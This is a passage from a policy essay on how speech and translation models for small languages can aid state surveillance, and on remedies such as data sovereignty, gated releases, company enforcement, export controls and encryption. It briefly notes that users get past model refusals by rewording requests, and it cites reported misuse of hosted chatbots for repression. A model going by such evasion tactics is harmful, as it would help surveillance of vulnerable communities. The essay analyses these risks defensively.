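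Communities have the most control over services they run themselves and recordings they have never published. In both cases, control depends on possession, the last principle added to OCAP. But a government can seize a community's server or threaten the person who holds the password, and a small community may lack the money to store its archive safely.

### When the state claims data sovereignty

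Te Mana Raraunga explains on its website that "data sovereignty" typically means that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored, which is how governments usually use the phrase. Indigenous data sovereignty instead makes data subject to the laws of the nation from which it was collected. If recordings of Tibetans are stored on a server in Lhasa, the first definition gives authority over them to the Chinese state, while the second would give it to Tibetans.

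Where a community's recordings can be stored safely depends on its relationship with the state. Keeping Māori recordings in New Zealand makes it easier for Māori to control them, because they have some influence through the country's courts and politics. Keeping Uyghur recordings in Xinjiang would put them within reach of the police. The Māori storage rule is meant to give the community control, which Uyghurs would be more likely to get from a server abroad controlled by people they trust.

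Governments can also present central control as protection from foreigners. A ministry that gathers all its minorities' recordings into one collection may keep them from American companies but still give speakers no say in their use. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* reports a similar point by Deshni Govender, who told a workshop that people extract data within countries as well as across borders. NOODL and Esethu mostly do not address this problem, because they separate insiders from outsiders by country or continent. Both treat Mali's government as an insider when it uses recordings of Tamasheq, even if the speakers regard it as a threat.

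### Who could consent for Uyghurs or Tibetans?

All these frameworks need someone who can speak for the community. CARE requires representatives of the relevant Indigenous communities to take part in data decisions, and OCAP refers to First Nations' representative bodies. Māori are well placed to provide them. They make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, and Kukutai attributes their progress partly to the Treaty, to tribes with real economic and political power, and to a government with little perceived corruption.

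Uyghurs and Tibetans in China have no independent body that could tell a ministry to delete its recordings. An organisation that tried would put its members in danger, since police in Tibet have treated even advocacy for language rights as an offence. Outside researchers who asked people there for their views could also endanger them.

An official association might still sign a consent form. Minzu University, for example, employs specialists in minority languages and says its work serves minorities. But a state body's consent to a state project would not be evidence of what speakers want. The Māori principle that group rights can prevail over individual ones would be dangerous here, because officials could invoke the "community" to overrule a Tibetan who objected to the use of her voice.

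People in exile can speak more freely, though many have relatives in China whom the police could pressure. They can decide about recordings of themselves, but letting them decide for people at home, whose needs may differ, is harder to justify. A Tibetan in Switzerland might oppose releasing a medical speech recogniser because the police could adapt it. An elderly nomad who speaks no Chinese might want it anyway, particularly if she assumes the police already have something better.

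Omino, as reported by Digital Watch, distinguishes the language community that preserves a language from the data community that creates a dataset. Tibetan volunteers in India could form a data community and properly agree on how to use their own recordings. But a recogniser trained on their speech may also work on calls in Lhasa, so their agreement affects a much larger language community that was not consulted. Such disagreements also occur in free countries. In its research on African language projects, the Carnegie Endowment describes communities with distinct and often conflicting interests.

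No procedure can produce real collective consent under these conditions, but some decisions would be easier to defend. A project could record only people outside China who understand the risk, let exile groups and independent linguists object before anything is released, and begin with material that has an obvious use, such as phrases for a clinic. Thousands of hours of casual conversation would be much harder to justify, because they would be more useful for monitoring calls. Publishing in stages would also help, because a project cannot take back recordings once it has released them.

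Waiting leaves people without software they need now, and it may do little to slow the Chinese state. Consent matters more in practice in a country such as Mali, where a decision by Tamasheq speakers living abroad could change what the state is able to do, although they too would be deciding for people who could not safely take part.

### Where communities have leverage

A supporter could fairly reply that these frameworks were never meant to stop secret policing. OCAP was a response to researchers who took information from First Nations and gave nothing back, and NOODL is a response to companies that build products from African data. Researchers and companies often need something from the community, such as new recordings, native speakers to check transcripts, or permission that satisfies a funder, so the community can refuse or ask for something in return.

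Communities have limited power over how their language data are used. According to Tarkowski, funders of African datasets typically require projects to release them under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that gives up all rights. Under those terms, a community cannot ask for a benefit or forbid surveillance. Okorie wants funders to be less prescriptive, so that a project and the people it records can choose their own terms.

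The same bargaining power could limit surveillance indirectly. Governments often buy language technology from private suppliers, some of which also want to sell to hospitals, schools and broadcasters. A community that controls recordings a supplier needs could share them only if the supplier agrees not to do police or intelligence work. The supplier might refuse. If it agreed and then broke its promise, the community could try to enforce the contract and could withhold its next set of recordings.

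## What can developers, funders and governments do about the risk?

Developers, funders and governments can make monitoring a small language slower and more expensive for contractors and poorly equipped agencies, but they cannot take software away from a state that already has it. The most promising measures either target the customer, for example by closing a surveillance contractor's account, or protect messages in every language, as encryption does. Checklists and licences mainly influence people who already want to avoid causing harm.

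### Choosing what to build

The risk is easiest to reduce before a project starts. Kaffee and colleagues drew up a checklist of eight questions for language researchers and want conferences to add it to the ethics forms that authors already complete. The first question is whether the team has explained what its data or software is for. The next four are about whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress a group, or to manipulate people. The last three are about whether the team used its institution's resources to limit misuse, had ethics training that covered misuse, and got an ethics board's approval after a review for dual use.

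Developers of a speech recogniser or translation model will nearly always have to answer yes to the surveillance question, and the checklist gives no guidance on what to do next. Kaffee and colleagues describe checklists as a starting point. A more useful follow-up would be to ask which governments distrust the speakers, what software those governments already have, and how much the new release would add to it.

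Many researchers do little about misuse. Of the 48 people in the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% often or always thought about it. About 32% took no steps to prevent misuse. About 23% chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, which was the most common precaution.

Researchers may not be good at judging which tasks those are. Respondents rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 11 research areas with enough answers, information retrieval and text mining were rated least vulnerable, with an average of 2.7. Yet search allowed English-speaking analysts in the MATERIAL programme to find passages in languages they did not know. The ranking is uncertain because some averages rest on as few as three answers, but it is a reason not to rely on researchers' intuition.

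The table compares some projects a team might choose.

| Project | Main benefit to speakers | What a security service gains |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and fonts | Writing in their own language | More searchable text, but no help understanding it |
| Offline translator for clinic phrases | Describing symptoms | Little outside medicine |
| Translation into the small language | Reading notices and news | Mainly a way to address speakers |
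| Translation out of the small language | Making themselves understood | The ability to read messages |
| Bulk speech search | Finding stories in an archive | The ability to search intercepted calls |
| Dialect classification | Reaching a recogniser that suits their speech | Clues to where a speaker comes from |

A team could release a model that translates only into the small language, since an outsider who wants to read messages needs to translate out of it. But an engineer could use the model's output to train a new one that translates in the opposite direction. The new model would probably be worse than one trained on human writing, but it might still be good enough for a rough search of messages.

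Safer projects also leave out some of the people who most need help. A keyboard does not help someone who cannot read, and a phrase translator cannot handle a question its designers did not foresee. A narrower task makes most sense when it meets the need just as well. For example, a clinic that wants to explain 200 common instructions does not need software that can transcribe any conversation.

### Review by funders and conferences

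Funders can ask about surveillance before they award a grant. University ethics boards usually examine harm to the people who take part in a study, so they could approve a project to record speech if every speaker had consented, even if the resulting software put the speakers' neighbours at risk. Kaffee and colleagues describe a proposal by Michael Bernstein and others for an "Ethics and Society Review", in which a separate board considers a research project's effects on society, including mass surveillance by an authoritarian government. In a trial, such a board influenced the proposals it reviewed.

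The executive board of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, has also asked its special interest groups what harm their research could do and how they could raise awareness of it. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports the answers of 23 researchers who work on software that writes text. They suggested reviewing research proposals, requiring papers to include a section on their limitations, and writing guidelines for developers. The special interest group for this research has 400 to 500 members on its mailing list, so these answers may not be typical.

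The respondents' answers also show why agreement on small languages would be difficult. They listed the neglect of minority languages among the harms of current technology, and one suggested remedy was to release as much as possible as open source so that others could examine it. A reviewer worried about police use might recommend releasing as little as possible.

A review cannot anticipate every misuse, but it can examine specific risks. One respondent called the question about harms "ridiculous", because people can misuse matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Unlike these objects, the first speech recogniser for a language may noticeably change what a particular government can do, and a reviewer can find out whether that government intercepts calls and whether it already has a similar tool.

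Review can stop or change a project at a university that depends on outside grants, but it won't stop the state laboratory at Minzu University, whose funder wants the monitoring. Review is also a greater burden for small projects. A large company has staff to write risk assessments, while two teachers running a language project would have to take time away from recording and translating. Funders could reduce this burden by paying for the review and finding people who know the country.

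### Open weights, gated downloads and hosted services

A developer that decides to release a model has three main options. It can publish the weights, let people download them only after they identify themselves and accept terms, or keep the model on its own servers and let people send it text or recordings. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, uses the last option for its speech tools.

Meta published the weights of both its best-known systems for small languages, but on different terms. Meta AI's *nllb-200-distilled-600M* page lists a non-commercial Creative Commons licence for the No Language Left Behind translation model. Meta AI's *nllb-200-3.3B* page describes a larger version as mainly for research and "not released for production deployment". Omnilingual ASR, its 2025 speech recogniser, has far fewer restrictions. Meta AI's *Model Card for omniASR-CTC-1B* lists an Apache 2.0 licence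 for the model and code, and a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution for the accompanying speech collection. Businesses can therefore build the recogniser into products without paying Meta or asking permission.

Neither the translation model's licence nor the recogniser's forbids surveillance. The translation model's non-commercial terms, like the Esethu licence, might deter a private supplier but probably not a police force that used the model internally. They could also stop a start-up from selling a translation service to clinics, so the recogniser's permissive licence is clearly better for speakers.

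VentureBeat's *Meta returns to open source AI with Omnilingual ASR models* contrasts the new licence with the more restrictive terms of Meta's earlier Llama language models, which limited use by the largest companies. Llama's terms also prohibited uses including espionage, but the operators in OpenAI's "Peer Review" case still chose Llama 3.1 for their tool to monitor foreign social media.

The case for publishing the weights anyway is strong. According to Keren and colleagues, health workers in Nigeria are already using Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa in community clinics. They argue that open release lets people outside large AI companies develop their own tools. They acknowledge that others could use the system for surveillance or unwanted moderation, and call for communities to take part in governing it. Such participation could influence only what Meta collects and releases next.

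The smallest version of the recogniser could help both speakers of these languages and agencies that monitor them. It is a 1.3-gigabyte download and needs about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a clinic could run it on its own computer without sending patients' recordings to a company. On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, it transcribes an hour of speech in about 3.6 seconds, according to Meta AI. At that speed, an agency that intercepts 100,000 hours of calls a day could transcribe them all with five such chips. With the most accurate ordinary version, it would need nearly 400. A poor agency might search all its calls with the small model and use the large one only on those that look interesting.

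Gated downloads would stop people who want to remain anonymous, and would leave a record of who took the model. They would be less effective against a state, which can apply through a university or an ordinary-looking company. A vetted user can also pass the file on. Honest users would mainly face delay and uncertainty, especially if the application is in English and nobody answers it for weeks.

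A hosted service gives the developer the most control, but it requires an internet connection, which many rural speakers lack, and it sends users' words to someone else's server. A developer could combine approaches by publishing text tools, hosting the speech recogniser and giving offline copies to selected clinics. This would limit copying while still reaching some people without reliable reception, though one leaked copy would undo much of the protection.

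### What a company can do about its own customers

Companies that host models can forbid their use for surveillance and enforce the rule. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, notes that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits monitoring or profiling people without their consent. Anthropic says that in each case in its September report it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

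The policy can stop users who depend on the hosted model, such as the contractor who used Claude to write to potential informants in Syrian Arabic. It does little once a user has built software that runs elsewhere, as in Mali. Some users also hid their location with VPNs, services that route a connection through another country. Refusals are unreliable too, since a user can reword a request and try again. To detect misuse, a company has to examine its customers' requests, which reduces the privacy of people who ask a chatbot about illness, asylum or family problems.

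Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, have proposed stronger measures. Their article in the online journal Just Security, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), responds to Anthropic's report. Transnational repression means a government's attempts to intimidate or silence people beyond its borders, such as exiled dissidents. The researchers base their proposals on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, under which companies should address human rights harms they are involved in.

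Pundyk and colleagues first propose that AI companies treat transnational repression as a category of its own in their disclosures. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, with surveillance and influence operations as separate categories. Pundyk and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing unusual detail, but point out that companies have no standard way of reporting such cases. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports few cases has few or has not looked for them.

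A common format could also record which languages a user asked the model to read, whether the model refused, and whether the user moved to another tool. These details would help show how often a commercial model lets an agency follow a language it otherwise could not, which current reports mostly don't show. Companies could publish totals by language without naming anyone, although for a very small language even a total might identify the community.

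Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to warn people their users have targeted. Google and Apple already warn users about state-backed attacks, which they can do because the targets are their own customers. But a Tibetan activist whose name appears in someone else's request to Claude may have no account with Anthropic. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they understand.

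A community warning could help people leave a compromised group chat or check strangers who contact them. But a vague warning could make members suspect each other, and an individual message to somebody in Xinjiang could be dangerous if the police read it. Companies would need a human translator and help from exile groups, since a mistake could lead people to take the wrong safety measures. Professional translation of a short warning is cheap, even for a language from which the company earns nothing.

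The researchers recommend detecting misuse by looking for combinations of activity rather than words associated with repression. A request to summarise social media posts is ordinary, but it becomes more suspicious if the same user also wants to locate the people who wrote them, infer their politics and identify their weaknesses. This approach suits small languages because it depends on the user's aims, so a company could notice the pattern without a list of sensitive words in Uyghur, for example.

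Monitoring accounts for signs of surveillance would produce false alarms. A human rights group that documents arrests may collect names, places, political affiliations and family connections, much as a police contractor does. If a company closed accounts automatically, it could cut off organisations that surveillance victims rely on. Human review and a quick appeal would reduce that risk, but reviewers would sometimes need to understand the language and the conflict.

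The last proposal is to preserve evidence. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of *Generative AI in transnational repression cases*, calls for companies to keep detailed records of incidents, including information that may identify those responsible. Courts and police have already dealt with cases in which digital repression led to physical harm. A record of someone's requests to a model could show intent that would be hard to prove from the resulting attack.

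Such records also contain information about the victims, so a theft or an abusive court order could expose them again. Pundyk and colleagues acknowledge that the law on what companies should keep varies between countries and remains disputed. Even good evidence may not bring the officials involved to trial. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) notes that state immunity and the territorial limits of courts make it hard for victims to get justice. Evidence may be more useful against a private contractor who travels or does business abroad.

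As of 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals. Any company that adopts them will see only what happens on its own service. Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit showed that a supplier can act when it learns of misuse, and that a customer can quickly move its data elsewhere.

### The US Entity List

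Governments can restrict sales to agencies and suppliers that a company might prefer to keep as customers. The main American tool is the Department of Commerce's Entity List. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department often refuses.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List over the repression in Xinjiang. They included police bodies in the region and eight companies, among them iFlytek. The listing made it harder for iFlytek to buy American chips and other components. The list controls what a company can receive from abroad, so it did not prohibit iFlytek from selling its own software to Chinese police.

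US export rules do not keep public language models from iFlytek, because they generally do not cover software that its developer has published for anyone to download, apart from some encryption software. They also generally exclude published information, such as a public collection of Uyghur recordings. A private model or an unpublished technical manual is easier to control, because someone has to send it to a particular customer. Hosted models are generally not covered, because the Commerce Department has long held that using software on a remote server does not normally count as exporting it.

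The rules nearly expanded to language models in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted open-weight models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The rule would have done little about small languages. Omnilingual ASR is open-weight, and because it has fewer than eight billion parameters, training it almost certainly took a tiny fraction of that many calculations.

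Another rule, from September 2025, extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The government suspended it that November for one year as part of a trade truce with China. In January 2026 it also began reviewing exports of some advanced chips to China case by case, rather than presuming refusal. Neither change concerned translation models or speech data.

Kondi found that companies under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview, remain major manufacturers of the surveillance equipment that Chinese government bodies buy. As China's own industry grows, measures against named manufacturers have less effect. Kondi recommends additional measures aimed at distributors and end users, and better checks by companies on who their customers are. Such checks could matter because foreign companies are still part of the supply chain, though they would work better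 for cameras and chips than for free downloads.

Putting a police bureau on the Entity List does little harm to minority speakers, but listing a whole company is less precise. A restriction that weakened iFlytek's police work could also weaken its products that help people read, study and communicate, including the Uyghur text recognition that linguists found useful when building CMiLBench.

### The EU's rules on cyber-surveillance

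The European Union controls exports of surveillance technology under Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. The regulation's list of controlled items includes equipment for intercepting mobile phones and some monitoring software for law enforcement. The software entry covers programs that search communications by personal identifiers, such as a name or phone number, and use the results to map a person's contacts or track their movements. A program that only searches phone calls for a Tamasheq word would not meet that description.

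Article 5 of the regulation can also cover unlisted technology that is "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or analysing data from communication systems. An exporter needs permission if the authorities warn it that a customer may use such technology for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own checks reveal that purpose, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs permission.

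This rule fits language technology better than the list does, but whether it applies depends on what the developer designed. A speech recogniser built into a secret interception system could qualify, but a general-purpose model or a dataset of people reading aloud probably would not, even if the buyer were a security service. Lakana 360, Mali's interception platform, might well have met the definition if a European company had exported it. However, a consultant, probably in Bamako, built it with the help of an American model, so there was no European export to stop.

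The EU updated its list of controlled goods in 2025, mainly to add items such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment. It did not add translation models or speech recognisers as such. The regulation calls for a broader evaluation between September 2026 and September 2028, when the Commission could address them.

It would be useful to tell companies that Article 5 covers custom transcription and translation sold as part of a covert monitoring system. This could stop a European supplier from adapting a model for a repressive ministry, adding local dialects and maintaining it. Many poorer agencies probably need that help more than they need the original model. Public releases would not be affected. A control on every speech recogniser for a small language would be a poor solution, because clinics and schools would need permission too.

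### Protection that works in any language

End-to-end encryption protects a message regardless of how well software can process its language. Only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys to read it, so a telephone company or messaging service that carries it sees only scrambled data. An agency that records this data cannot translate or search the message without the keys or a readable copy.

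Encryption would help most against systems that collect calls and messages in bulk from a network, as Mali's does. It helps much less if police seize an unlocked phone, install spyware or persuade a member of a group to share its messages. The user who tried to recruit informants on Uyghurs in Syria had collected messages from more than 100 groups on WhatsApp, which uses end-to-end encryption. A network can also record that two phones were connected, even if encryption keeps the contents of the call secret.

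End-to-end encryption also has drawbacks. Ordinary phone calls and text messages don't have it, so people need a smartphone, an internet connection and an app that their contacts use. The service cannot scan encrypted messages for incitement, although recipients can still report them. In a country where the government blocks encrypted apps, having one may attract attention. Developers can make these apps easier to use by translating their menus and safety warnings, which is a small project and would be of little use to a censor.

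Limits on data collection also work in every language. A health service that deletes recordings after transcribing them has less to hand over if the police demand its data. Processing speech on the user's phone leaves even less to hand over, because the service never receives the recording.

Governments could require their own agencies to get a court order before intercepting calls and set a date for deleting the recordings. A deletion date would stop an agency from storing recordings until it has software to search them. Such laws can restrain agencies that answer to independent courts and inspectors, but they offer little protection where the security services ignore the law.

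### Do restrictions mostly hurt speakers?

Critics can point out that capable states do not need the tools that restrictions would keep from honest users. If a foreign university withheld a Tibetan speech recogniser, China could keep developing its own, while a Tibetan school abroad would lose a useful tool. A small laboratory might abandon a project because it could not afford a legal review, leaving the work to a large company or a state. This is a convincing argument against broad restrictions on tools for languages for which a repressive government already has good software.

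That argument is less convincing for governments that depend on outsiders. For example, a developer could refuse to adapt a speech model for Mali's interception platform without depriving a clinic of anything. Measures aimed at a police contract or an abusive account avoid much of the harm that critics fear. They will not stop a determined state permanently, but even a one-year delay prevents it from searching some calls during that time and gives people time to adopt encrypted apps.

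A developer could make this compromise explicit. For example, if it had built the first reliable recogniser for Tamasheq, it could host the full model, give health workers offline versions, and promise to reconsider the restriction after a year. If someone else had published an equally good recogniser by then, the developer should publish its own, because the restriction would inconvenience speakers without keeping anything from the state.
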